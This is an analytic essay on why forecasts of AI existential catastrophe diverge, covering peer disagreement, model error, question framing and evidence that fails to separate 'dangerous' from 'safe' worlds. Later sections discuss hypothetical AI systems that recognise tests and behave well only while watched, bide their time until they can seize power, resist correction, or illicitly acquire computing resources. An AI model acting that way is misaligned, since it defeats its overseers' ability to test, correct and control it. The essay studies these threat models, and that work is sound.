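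If all 99 copied their answer from one teacher, though, the majority has only the teacher's 60% chance of being right. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that the members of each group had arrived at their university's view independently. Kelly concludes that we should heavily discount the numbers on both sides. Even when two people haven't influenced each other, their agreement counts as one opinion if we know in advance that they will react to the evidence in the same way.

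Many people who worry about AI have read the same few authors and work in the same places, and many who don't worry follow the same few prominent critics. A thousand signatures on an open letter may therefore represent far fewer than a thousand separate judgments. Conciliation can make the problem worse. Suppose Ann and Bob compromise on 10%, a number neither would have given on their own, and both publish it. Carol, who didn't hear their conversation, assumes they reached it independently and concludes that the figure is well supported. She could avoid this mistake if people published both the estimate they reached by themselves and the one they hold after hearing from others.

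### Whether conciliation undermines itself

Weatherson raises a different problem for the equal weight view. Anyone who holds the view has peers who reject it, so the view itself implies that they should become less confident in it. Ann could then tell Bob that the view requires her to doubt it as well as to move toward his estimate.

Defenders of the equal weight view could exempt it from its own rule, but they would need a good reason to treat disagreement about this kind of philosophy as special. Bogardus (2009) looks for one in the distinction between knowing something from reports and knowing it by direct acquaintance. But Ann's opponents may feel directly acquainted with the opposite truth.

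Christensen accepts that if half of his peers read his paper carefully and remain unconvinced, and he has no independent reason to think the mistake is theirs, he should become less confident of its conclusions. That would give him less reason to conciliate, but still some. If Ann gives equal credence to the view that she should move from 20% to 10% and the view that she may stay at 20%, a natural compromise is 15%, which is still a move toward Bob's estimate.

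Christensen answers the charge that conciliation discards good reasons by arguing that Bob's dissent bears on whether Ann's reasons are as good as she thinks. If she judged the evidence correctly, his dissent is misleading, but people have to respond even to misleading evidence when they can't recognize that it is misleading. Christensen concedes that conciliation may slow research, since knowledge may advance fastest when researchers pursue many rival answers, and people may find it easier to pursue an answer they are sure of. But that is a reason to keep working on an unpopular hypothesis, which a researcher can do while giving it only a 5% chance of being true.

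## Why very small probabilities are hard to state and to check

People can learn from each other's estimates only if they know what the numbers mean, and very low numbers are the hardest to interpret. Most people have some feel for the difference between 20% and 40%, but few could say what would make them answer 0.1% instead of 0.001%. Yet the odds of those two answers differ by a factor of about 100, compared with a factor of 76 for 20% and 95%.

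### Arguments that might be wrong

Suppose an engineer presents a careful argument that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. To get the overall probability, we have to include the case in which it isn't. If X is the catastrophe, then

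P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Say the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the risk would then be 5%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the engineer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. The engineer could refine the argument until it gave one in a trillion, and the total would barely move.

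A 1% chance that an argument has a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the calculation may contain a mistake, the model may leave something out, or the background theory may be wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, more than a hundred times too low, before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

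The main test case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven, New York, would create a form of matter that consumes the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the risk it was meant to measure. It was in fact flawed, because it relied on cosmic rays not having destroyed the Earth and the stars, which anyone alive to consider the question would observe however dangerous the collisions were. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the problem. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument for safety may still have a true conclusion.

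*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had worked on the safety of a later collider spoke of a more extreme figure, a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument had only a one in a billion chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case were also one in a billion, the total risk would be about 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times his figure.

### When this sets a floor

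The second term of the formula sets a minimum for anyone's estimate, but that minimum depends on the risk if the argument is unsound, which is easy to get wrong. For example, someone might argue that a particular lottery ticket won't win because a million tickets are in the draw. The argument might be unsound, since the lottery may be rigged. But a rigged lottery is no more likely to favor this ticket than any other, so the ticket's chance stays at about one in a million. Someone who thought the argument had a 1% chance of being unsound, and cautiously gave the ticket a 5% chance of winning in that case, would get about 1 in 2,000. The same reasoning applies to every ticket, so the chances of the million tickets would add up to about 500 instead of 1.

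The formula would also lead to absurd conclusions if we used 5% for every imaginable disaster. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that, by their reasoning, we shouldn't drop a pencil because nobody can prove that it won't end the world. They answer that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. A low estimate is open to doubt when we would still have some reason for concern if the reassuring argument failed.

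Advanced AI is more like the colliders than the pencil, because people have described ways in which it could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, but would raise it to 20% if his argument for safety turned out to be unsound. He can then allow at most a 0.6% chance that the argument is unsound, which is very confident for an argument about an unprecedented technology. If he would raise his estimate only to 1%, he can allow up to a 12% chance, and his position looks much more reasonable. The probability he would give without the argument is close to what earlier sections called a prior, so the formula can't settle a dispute between people whose priors differ.

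He can also lower the floor with a second argument. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the engineer's example falls from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 170,000. This works only if the arguments can't fail for the same reason. "AI progress will be slow" and "we will have time to fix problems as they appear" are not independent, because fast progress would undermine both.

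The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If the argument behind Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate had a 5% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case were 20%, the total would be about 96%. The odds of catastrophe would fall from about 10,000:1 to 24:1.

### Multiplying the steps

Another way to reach a small probability is to divide a catastrophe into steps and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which considers only catastrophes by 2070 in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

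| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
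| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The estimate can double without a major change of mind at any one step. Raising the first five numbers to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% is enough, and few people could tell by introspection whether they believed the old numbers or the new ones.

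Larger errors build up quickly. If each of six factors is half what it should be, the product is too low by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. Carlsmith's own estimate can't be too low by this much, because doubling 65% would give 130%. Only his two 40% factors have room to double, and doubling both would bring the total to about 21%. An error of 64 times is mainly a risk for people who assign low numbers at every step, and they are the ones who end up with very low totals. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so if each factor is off by one bit (a factor of two), up or down at random, the total is typically off by about 2.4 bits instead of six.

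Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the errors usually don't cancel. He calls the method the "multiple-stage fallacy" and argues that it can make almost anything look improbable. One of his examples is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won. Yudkowsky says people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and don't really imagine the earlier steps having happened when they judge the later ones.

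That last mistake can matter a lot. Suppose a candidate faces six stages and has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. A strong candidate survives each stage with probability 90%, and a weak one with probability 40%. The candidate's chance of surviving the first stage is therefore 50%. But anyone who has survived five stages is probably strong, so his chance of surviving the sixth is about 87%. His chance of surviving all six is 11%, seven times what we get by multiplying six 50% chances together. Likewise, if AI systems had already seized enough power to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage, many of our present reasons for expecting people to stop them would have turned out to be bad.

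Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional, which offers some protection, but a person can write "given the earlier premises" without properly picturing a world in which those premises are true.

People who expect a catastrophe can make the same mistake in reverse. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that survival requires many things to go right. Researchers have to solve the technical problem, the organization that builds the AI has to use the solution, and the rest of the world has to let it. If we list six such requirements and give each a 50% chance, multiplying them gives humanity a 1.6% chance of surviving. But a world competent enough to meet the first three is more likely than average to meet the rest, and there may be ways of surviving that aren't on the list.

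So someone who assigns 50% to every step can arrive at a 1.6% or a 98.4% chance of catastrophe, depending on which outcome they divided into steps. The odds differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, or 12 bits, compared with 7.7 bits between the concerned group and the skeptics. A chain of steps is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for producing a number that either should trust. Anyone who wants the number should build the chain in both directions and ask why the answers differ.

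### How the question is asked

People may give very different probabilities depending on how the question is asked, even if they haven't multiplied anything. The Forecasting Research Institute found this when it put questions from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to the public, as its research director, Ezra Karger, describes in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When asked for ordinary percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. These numbers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

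The institute then asked the same people the question in a different form. The sample was 912 college graduates. They saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for AI. The study's report, introduced in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, gives the details.

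The AI figure fell by a factor of about 600,000, or 19 bits, although nobody had given the respondents any new facts about AI. In bits, that drop is two and a half times the gap between the concerned group and the skeptics.

The new form of the question may have pushed people toward the bottom of a different scale, so 1 in 30 million isn't necessarily closer than 2% to what they really think. When the institute removed the lowest of the reference events in a follow-up, several respondents chose the new lowest number. Karger says they may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. The experiment also changed two things at once, the reference events and the "1 in X" format, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

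Estimates given as percentages are also prone to bias. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people tend to overestimate rare events and to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. One reason is that small probabilities leave more room to err upward than downward. If the right answer is 0.1%, a careless forecaster can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points but too high by nearly 100. These errors especially distort averages. If 98 people say one in a million and two misread the question and say 50%, the average is about 1%.

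Karger's example of the problem is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist, and then answered about 15%.

Reference events can also help. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and he said the actual figure was around 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but questions like this have known answers, so researchers can use them to test which ways of asking work best. It is less clear whether the results apply to AI, since there are no records of past deaths to check estimates against.

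As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" question on superforecasters or AI experts. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change an estimate by a factor of 600. The two groups in the institute's later study answered the same question, so its wording can't have created their disagreement, but it could have affected how large the disagreement looks. A skeptic who means "very unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" might write 0.1% on one form and 0.0001% on another, and the gap would grow by ten bits even though his expectations hadn't changed.

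### How many events it takes to tell who is right

With enough events, we could find out which of two forecasters is better calibrated. Suppose Carol says that each of a long series of independent events has a 1% chance of happening, Dan says 0.1%, and Carol is right. We start out thinking each of them is equally likely to be right, and we want evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 in Carol's favor, which would make us about 95% sure that she is.

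Whenever one of the events happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.001 = 10, or 3.32 bits for Carol. Whenever one doesn't happen, it is 0.99/0.999 ≈ 0.991, or about 0.013 bits for Dan. Since 1% of the events happen, the average gain for Carol per event is

0.01 × 3.32 − 0.99 × 0.013 ≈ 0.0203 bits

A likelihood ratio of 20 is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Dividing 4.32 by 0.0203 gives about 213 events.

Statisticians call the average gain the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two forecasts. It is also the difference between the forecasters' expected *log scores*. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) works out the case of a rival who always says 50% and connects it to betting. The divergence is the rate at which the better forecaster's money would grow if she bet against the other using a rule J. L.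 Kelly published in 1956.

The evidence from 213 events reaches the target only on average, and with events this rare, luck matters a lot. There is a 12% chance that none of the 213 events happens, in which case the record favors Dan by about seven to one even though he is wrong. Continuing until the likelihood ratio reached 20 would take somewhat more than 213 events on average, because the event that takes the ratio past 20 usually takes it well past. If Dan were right instead, the same calculation would give about 445 events, since nearly all of his evidence comes from events not happening.

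By this standard, a few independent repetitions should be enough to settle the disagreement about AI, but this century happens only once. If 20% were right, it would take about four events, on average, to get a likelihood ratio of 20 against 0.12%. If 0.12% were right, it would take about 14 to get the same ratio against 20%. Surviving until 2100 would favor the skeptics by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25, or a third of a bit.

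Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, such as scoring people on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that questions resolving by 2030 will help show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term existential risk. It would still be uncertain how far their skill applies to an unprecedented event.

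Another substitute is to reward people for predicting what a group of good forecasters will say. Karger and his colleagues tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions whose answers could be checked. A third of them received no reward for accuracy, a third were paid for being close to the truth, and a third were paid for being close to the superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the group with no such reward. For extinction, though, nobody can check whether the superforecasters are close to the truth, so this method could reward people for copying a mistake the superforecasters share.

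### Whether to use the numbers at all

In the critique mentioned earlier, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. They distinguish three ways of arriving at a probability: counting past cases, as an insurer does with accidents; calculating from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path; and personal judgment. For AI catastrophe we have neither suitable past cases nor such a theory, which leaves only the third. They think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a judgment that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

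The usual reply is that decisions imply a probability anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with rough, contested probabilities based on expert judgment, and that they can't avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options. It compares their position to that of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

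Suppose a proposed treaty would cut the risk of AI catastrophe by a tenth but add a 0.1% chance of an equally bad war. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the treaty removes two percentage points of risk and adds 0.1, so it is well worth signing. If the risk is 0.12%, the treaty removes only about 0.01 points and makes things worse overall. The break-even point is 1%. A government that refuses to sign because of the added war risk is acting as if the risk of AI catastrophe were below 1%, even if it never names a figure. A preference for policies that are worthwhile even if the AI risk is negligible would also rule out the treaty, so that preference isn't neutral between people who hold the high estimate and people who hold the low one.

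However, the reply doesn't make anyone's number more reliable. The government's refusal is consistent with any probability below 1%, and it could also come from doubt about whether the treaty would work. The estimate that the treaty would cut the risk by a tenth is as much a guess as the estimate of the risk. Officials could also hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but if the range runs from 0.12% to 20%, they still have to decide whether to sign.

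Another worry is that very small probabilities of enormous disasters could justify almost anything. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with a fortune so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to outweigh the loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That is true of both groups' medians, since even 0.12% is about 1 in 830, and no airline would fly a plane with that chance of crashing, but it isn't true of the public's answer of 1 in 30 million when the question included reference events. Anyone who wants to dismiss AI risk as Pascal's mugging therefore has to defend an estimate near the bottom of the range, where model error and the wording of the question can affect the answer most.

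Karger recommends working through a decision with the superforecasters' estimates and again with the experts'. It doesn't matter much whom we believe if the answer is the same, but if it changes, we should be less confident in the decision. His example is a report by the economist Matt Clancy on whether the benefits of faster scientific progress outweigh its dangers. Many of its results depended on which group's estimates Clancy used.

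## When dangerous and safe worlds look the same beforehand

Some people think that a future in which AI destroys humanity and one in which it doesn't would look much the same until shortly before the catastrophe. In the same way, a bridge that will collapse under its first heavy truck may carry bicycles as well as one that will stand for a century, so nobody could tell them apart by watching bicycles cross. If they're right about AI, Ann and Bob may never see evidence that could settle their disagreement in time.

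### A model with two worlds

Suppose there are only two possibilities. In the *dangerous world*, building highly capable AI by roughly present methods has an 80% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. In the *safe world*, the chance is zero. A person's overall estimate is then

P(catastrophe) = 0.8 × P(dangerous world)

Ann's 20% corresponds to a 25% credence that we live in the dangerous world, and Bob's 0.12% corresponds to 0.15%. Their odds for the dangerous world differ by a factor of about 222, or 7.8 bits.

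If everything Ann and Bob have observed is as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their odds don't change. Ann rightly stays at 25% and Bob at 0.15%, however many more observations of this kind they make.

If dangerous and safe worlds look the same beforehand, that could explain why a disagreement lasts, but not how it arose. If Ann and Bob had both started at 2%, and everything either of them had learned was equally likely in both worlds (a likelihood ratio of 1), both would still be at 2%, even if they had seen different evidence. So anyone who says the two worlds look exactly alike can't explain the disagreement by saying that the other side has seen less. They have to say that the priors differ or that somebody has reasoned badly.

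The worlds also have to look very similar for the argument to work. If an observation is only 5% more probable in the dangerous world, about 111 independent observations like it would raise Bob's probability from 0.15% to 25%. Independent observations are hard to get, though, since we learn little more from running one test 111 times on the same AI model than from running it once.

### Before and after

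A weak AI system would do little damage in either world because it isn't able to. A capable system might also behave well in either world, but in the dangerous one this might be because people are watching it and could still shut it down.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this idea in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into the period before an AI could kill everyone or resist correction and the period after. Researchers can safely test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, when a failure would leave nobody to try again.

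They compare this to testing whether a co-worker would make a good dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town. If he behaves well, we learn little, because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, and he has never had the option of ordering an army to intimidate a parliament.

Researchers could try to trick a weaker system into believing that it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system dim enough to fall for this differs from one that isn't, and that being told about a weapon differs from building and understanding one. Researchers could also try to read a system's internal states and reproduce in the laboratory the state it would be in if it had a real chance to seize power. That would require a theory of how artificial minds work, which nobody could have tested in the conditions that matter. The system's mind might also change a great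 deal as it became more intelligent or designed its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as some designers of space probes have, but say this requires a solid understanding that they think AI researchers lack.

In the two-world model, this is an argument that present tests have a likelihood ratio close to 1. It gives Ann a reason not to lower her estimate when AI systems behave well, but it gives Bob no reason to raise his. Yudkowsky and Soares get their high estimate from a separate argument that training gives AI systems unpredictable preferences that almost certainly differ from ours. Someone who finds that argument weak could accept what they say about before and after and still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.15%.

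The argument also supports a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 only if dangerous systems always recognize a test. Suppose a safe system passes a demanding test 95% of the time. A dangerous one also passes 95% of the time if it recognizes the test, but only 30% of the time if it doesn't. If it has a 90% chance of recognizing the test, it passes 88.5% of the time overall. A pass then multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.885/0.95, or about 0.93, so it provides little reassurance. A failure multiplies them by 0.115/0.05, or 2.3, so the test can still provide a useful warning.

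In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject a sharp division between the time before AI could take over and the time after. They work at the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They point out that there is a long continuum between a powerless agent and one that can easily take over. Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in the middle, since nobody can simply switch it off but it can't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through similar stages, during which people can notice and correct problems. They say language models became far more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

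Intermediate stages would give us more to observe. Whether the observations would distinguish the two worlds depends on what a dangerous system would do with limited power. If it grabbed whatever it could, people would see failed attempts long before a successful one, but a system that could plan far ahead might wait. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such systems to captive dragons that will roast their captors once grown, however fast they grow. But waiting makes sense only for a system that expects to still be running later or to have a successor with the same aims. Companies replace their models often, so a dangerous system might have to act early or lose its chance. The two worlds are therefore most likely to look alike if dangerous systems are patient and confident about their future.

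### What quiet years tell us

Perhaps the passage of time could settle what tests can't. Suppose that in the dangerous world, a catastrophe is equally likely to strike in any year that humanity reaches. If the rate is h per year, the probability of t quiet years is e^(−ht). For the chance of catastrophe to reach 80% in 75 years, we need e^(−75h) = 0.2, which gives

h = ln 5 / 75 ≈ 0.0215

or about 2.1% a year. In the safe world, every year is quiet. The likelihood ratio after t quiet years is therefore e^(−ht), and cutting the odds of the dangerous world tenfold takes ln 10 / h, or about 107 years.

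| Quiet years | Odds of the dangerous world multiplied by | Ann's credence in it | Bob's credence in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 21% | 0.12% |
| 32 | 0.5 | 14% | 0.08% |
| 75 | 0.2 | 6% | 0.03% |
| 107 | 0.1 | 3% | 0.015% |

Ann is right to become slightly less worried after each quiet year. Over a quiet decade, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe by the end of the 75 years falls from 20% to 16%. It falls a little faster than her credence in the dangerous world because less time remains for a catastrophe to happen. But she and Bob stay 7.8 bits apart because they agree on how much evidence a quiet year provides.

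Many worried people would say that the hazard hasn't begun. If only AI that outperforms people at nearly everything could cause a catastrophe, a quiet year before such AI exists is certain in both the dangerous and the safe world, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Quiet years after that AI arrives could be much more informative. If the dangerous world had an 80% chance of catastrophe within ten years of its arrival, 14 quiet years would cut the odds tenfold. Two people who disagree about whether the hazard has begun could therefore watch the same calm decade, and one could reasonably learn a great deal from it while the other learned nothing.

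### Probabilities that evidence can't pin down

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* extends the idea of indistinguishable worlds. It calls a probability *canonical* if every reasonable scientific framework would arrive at about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, even though no human has seen one, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't canonical, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

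The argument uses *partial identification*, an idea from the econometrician Charles Manski. Suppose you ask 100 people whether they support a policy, and only 70 answer, 35 of them yes. The share who support it is 35% if the 30 who didn't answer all oppose it, and 65% if they all support it. You can't tell from the data alone where in that range the true share lies, and surveying more people won't help much if the same proportion refuses to answer. In the two-world model, evidence that fits both worlds equally well leaves the chance of catastrophe somewhere between 0 and 80%, and any single number within that range comes from the prior.

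The essay argues that averaging over many theories does not necessarily prevent extreme estimates, because a change of framework can shift the weight of whole groups of theories at once, just as a change of programming language can change which hypotheses count as simple. If one framework gives the dangerous world a weight of w₁ and another gives it w₂, their estimates of catastrophe differ by 0.8 × (w₁ − w₂). If the first favors the dangerous world by 1,000 to 1 and the second favors the safe world by the same ratio, the difference is almost the full 80 percentage points. The essay acknowledges that the invariance theorem limits how far apart the frameworks can be, but that limit is loose.

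New evidence may also move the two frameworks' risk estimates in opposite directions, as the announcement of a model too dangerous to release did with Ann's and Bob's. In the essay's example, a new model finds many zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't know about. In a framework like Yudkowsky's, this is a sign that AI's abilities are growing faster than our control of them. In one that the essay loosely associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it is a warning that alerts governments and so lowers the risk.

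The essay models the gap between the frameworks as a random walk. Suppose the gap starts at eight bits and each observation widens or narrows it by one. If every observation narrows it, the gap closes after eight observations. If 40% of observations widen it, closing it takes an average of 40 observations, and if 49% do, it takes 400. If most observations widen the gap, it may never close.

This part of the essay is persuasive, but its claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the priors goes too far. If the dangerous world had a constant 2.1% chance of catastrophe each year, a thousand years without one would give 31 bits of evidence for the safe world. Someone could still believe in the dangerous world by supposing that the hazard hadn't begun, but they would have to divide their probability among the possible start dates, and they would lose some of it as each date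 passed without a catastrophe.

The essay also argues that nobody can fully specify an event such as "the permanent loss of humanity's potential", since humanity might always recover after the last time anyone checks. This is a problem for open-ended definitions, but less so for the Forecasting Research Institute's, which required a collapse to last at least a million years and so could in principle be checked.

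A reader objected to the essay with a thought experiment. Intelligent beings on a planet that no meteor has ever hit see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They would be foolish to call their chance of extinction unknowable, because they can work out the result from physics and geology. The reader argued that the same is true of AI, because disputes about AI catastrophe rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and we have plenty of everyday evidence about those. An ideal reasoner could even simulate a million civilizations building superintelligence and count how many survived.

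The essay's author replied that the inhabitants already know how meteors work from other observations, whereas people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. A large amount of data doesn't help if both theories predict all of it. Unlimited computing power doesn't help either, because a reasoner who doesn't know which causal laws are true doesn't know which simulation to run.

The reply is right about simulation, but it assumes that both theories predict exactly the same present. A parable that Yudkowsky and Soares tell for another purpose suggests how rare a perfect match may be. Aliens offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists who have just discovered Newton's laws want to accept, citing the laws' many successful predictions. They would fail, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. The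 parable shows how well a theory can do before it is tested in new conditions. Even before such tests, though, there were small signs of error, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which could have helped anyone comparing Newton's theory with Einstein's.

To break the deadlock, the essay proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way it should change their estimates. Its example is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. Suppose both sides gave this a 50% chance of happening by some date in the dangerous world and a 5% chance in the safe one. Seeing it by then would multiply the odds of the dangerous world by ten, and not seeing it would roughly halve them.

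### Theories that fit whatever happens

Barnett and his colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that nothing could refute, because it treats friendly behavior by current AI systems as compatible with hidden hostility. They compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be generous, or he might be planning to poison everyone, but a poisoning plot is implausible without specific evidence.

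The suspicion is absurd because we know from long experience that very few co-workers are poisoners. The cookies barely change the odds, since a poisoner would bring them too. Someone who assigns a low prior to hidden hostility in AI can reason the same way. But we have no comparable experience of machines more capable than we are, so the example doesn't show that Ann should adopt a low prior.

A better objection to a theory that accommodates everything is that it loses ground to a theory that makes specific, correct predictions. Suppose next year's AI systems could behave in any of four ways. Bob's theory predicts one of them with near certainty, while Ann's gives each a 25% chance. If the systems behave as Bob's theory predicted, the likelihood ratio is almost 4 to 1 in its favor, or almost two bits. Nothing has contradicted Ann's theory, but it put 75% of its probability on outcomes that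 didn't happen. After five such correct predictions, the ratio is about 1,000 to 1 in favor of Bob's theory.

Bob gets those two bits only if he makes his prediction beforehand. If he only says afterward that his theory predicted what happened, it may have been as flexible as Ann's. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* disputes the claim that recent AI progress obviously requires every good Bayesian, including Yudkowsky, to update in the same direction. To know which way to update, we have to work out what each hypothesis really implied, and that is most of the work in a case like this.

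Ann can also answer that her theory is about a later period. A geologist who thinks an earthquake will destroy a bridge and an engineer who thinks the bridge will stand can both predict that traffic will cross it tomorrow, so seeing the traffic cross is not evidence against the geologist's view. Similarly, Ann can adopt Bob's account of how present systems behave and disagree with him only about what comes later, which makes the likelihood ratio 1 again.

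How convincing this is depends on why she expects a catastrophe. If she thinks that current training methods give AI systems strange goals, current systems should show some sign of those goals, so she can't dismiss those systems as uninformative. Yudkowsky and Soares cite troubling behavior by present systems to support their view, although Barnett and his colleagues think that behavior looks human rather than alien. If she expects the danger to arise only from abilities that no system yet has, her theory can't be refuted for now, but she also has less evidence for it. The same holds for Bob. Observations that both theories predict can't favor either one, so being unfalsifiable in the short run isn't a fault of one side alone.

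### Keeping the prior, giving a range or suspending judgment

If the evidence doesn't distinguish the two worlds, the likelihood ratio is 1, so our odds should stay the same, whatever they were. This doesn't justify giving each world a 50% chance, which would make the chance of catastrophe 40%. The result of equal division also depends on how we describe the possibilities. If we split the safe world into one where AI systems are naturally friendly and one where people keep them under control, and give all three worlds equal chances, the chance of catastrophe drops to about 27%.

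If Ann and Bob conditionalize, they simply keep their priors. Their credences stay coherent, and each of them can make decisions. But those credences then depend more on where they started than on what they have learned about AI. Neither has found a way to show that their starting point is right, and "20%" and "0.12%" both sound more precise than the evidence supports.

Ann could instead hold an *imprecise credence*, a belief represented by a set of probabilities rather than one number. If she considers every prior between hers and Bob's reasonable, her credence in the dangerous world runs from 0.15% to 25%, and her estimate of catastrophe runs from 0.12% to 20%. When evidence arrives, she conditionalizes each member of the set separately. If Uniqueness is true and the one rational attitude to the evidence is a range, Ann's and Bob's single-number credences are both too precise.

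Using a range of priors also has drawbacks. If Ann's range is too wide, she can't learn. Suppose it includes every prior strictly between 0 and 1. Evidence that favors the dangerous world by 1,000 to 1 raises every value in the range, but lower values move up to replace the ones that rose, so her credence still covers everything between 0 and 1. A narrower range does move, though it can look less certain afterward. Evidence that favors the dangerous world by ten to one turns a range of 0.15% to 25% into about 1.5% to 77%. The ratio between the odds at the two ends stays the same, but the gap in percentage points is much wider.

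Decisions are harder too, since a range from 0.12% to 20% doesn't settle whether the treaty considered earlier is worthwhile. Ann might accept only gambles that have a positive expected value at every probability in her range. Suppose her credence in some event runs from 30% to 70%. One bet wins her $60 if the event happens and loses her $40 if it doesn't. Another wins her $60 if the event doesn't happen and loses her $40 if it does. By her rule she refuses each bet when it is offered, because at one end of her range it has an expected loss of $10. Yet the two together would have paid her $20 whatever happened. She could avoid this by planning for both bets in advance, but people don't always know which choices are coming. If she instead always acts on the highest number in her range, she will make the same decisions as someone whose probability of catastrophe is 20%.

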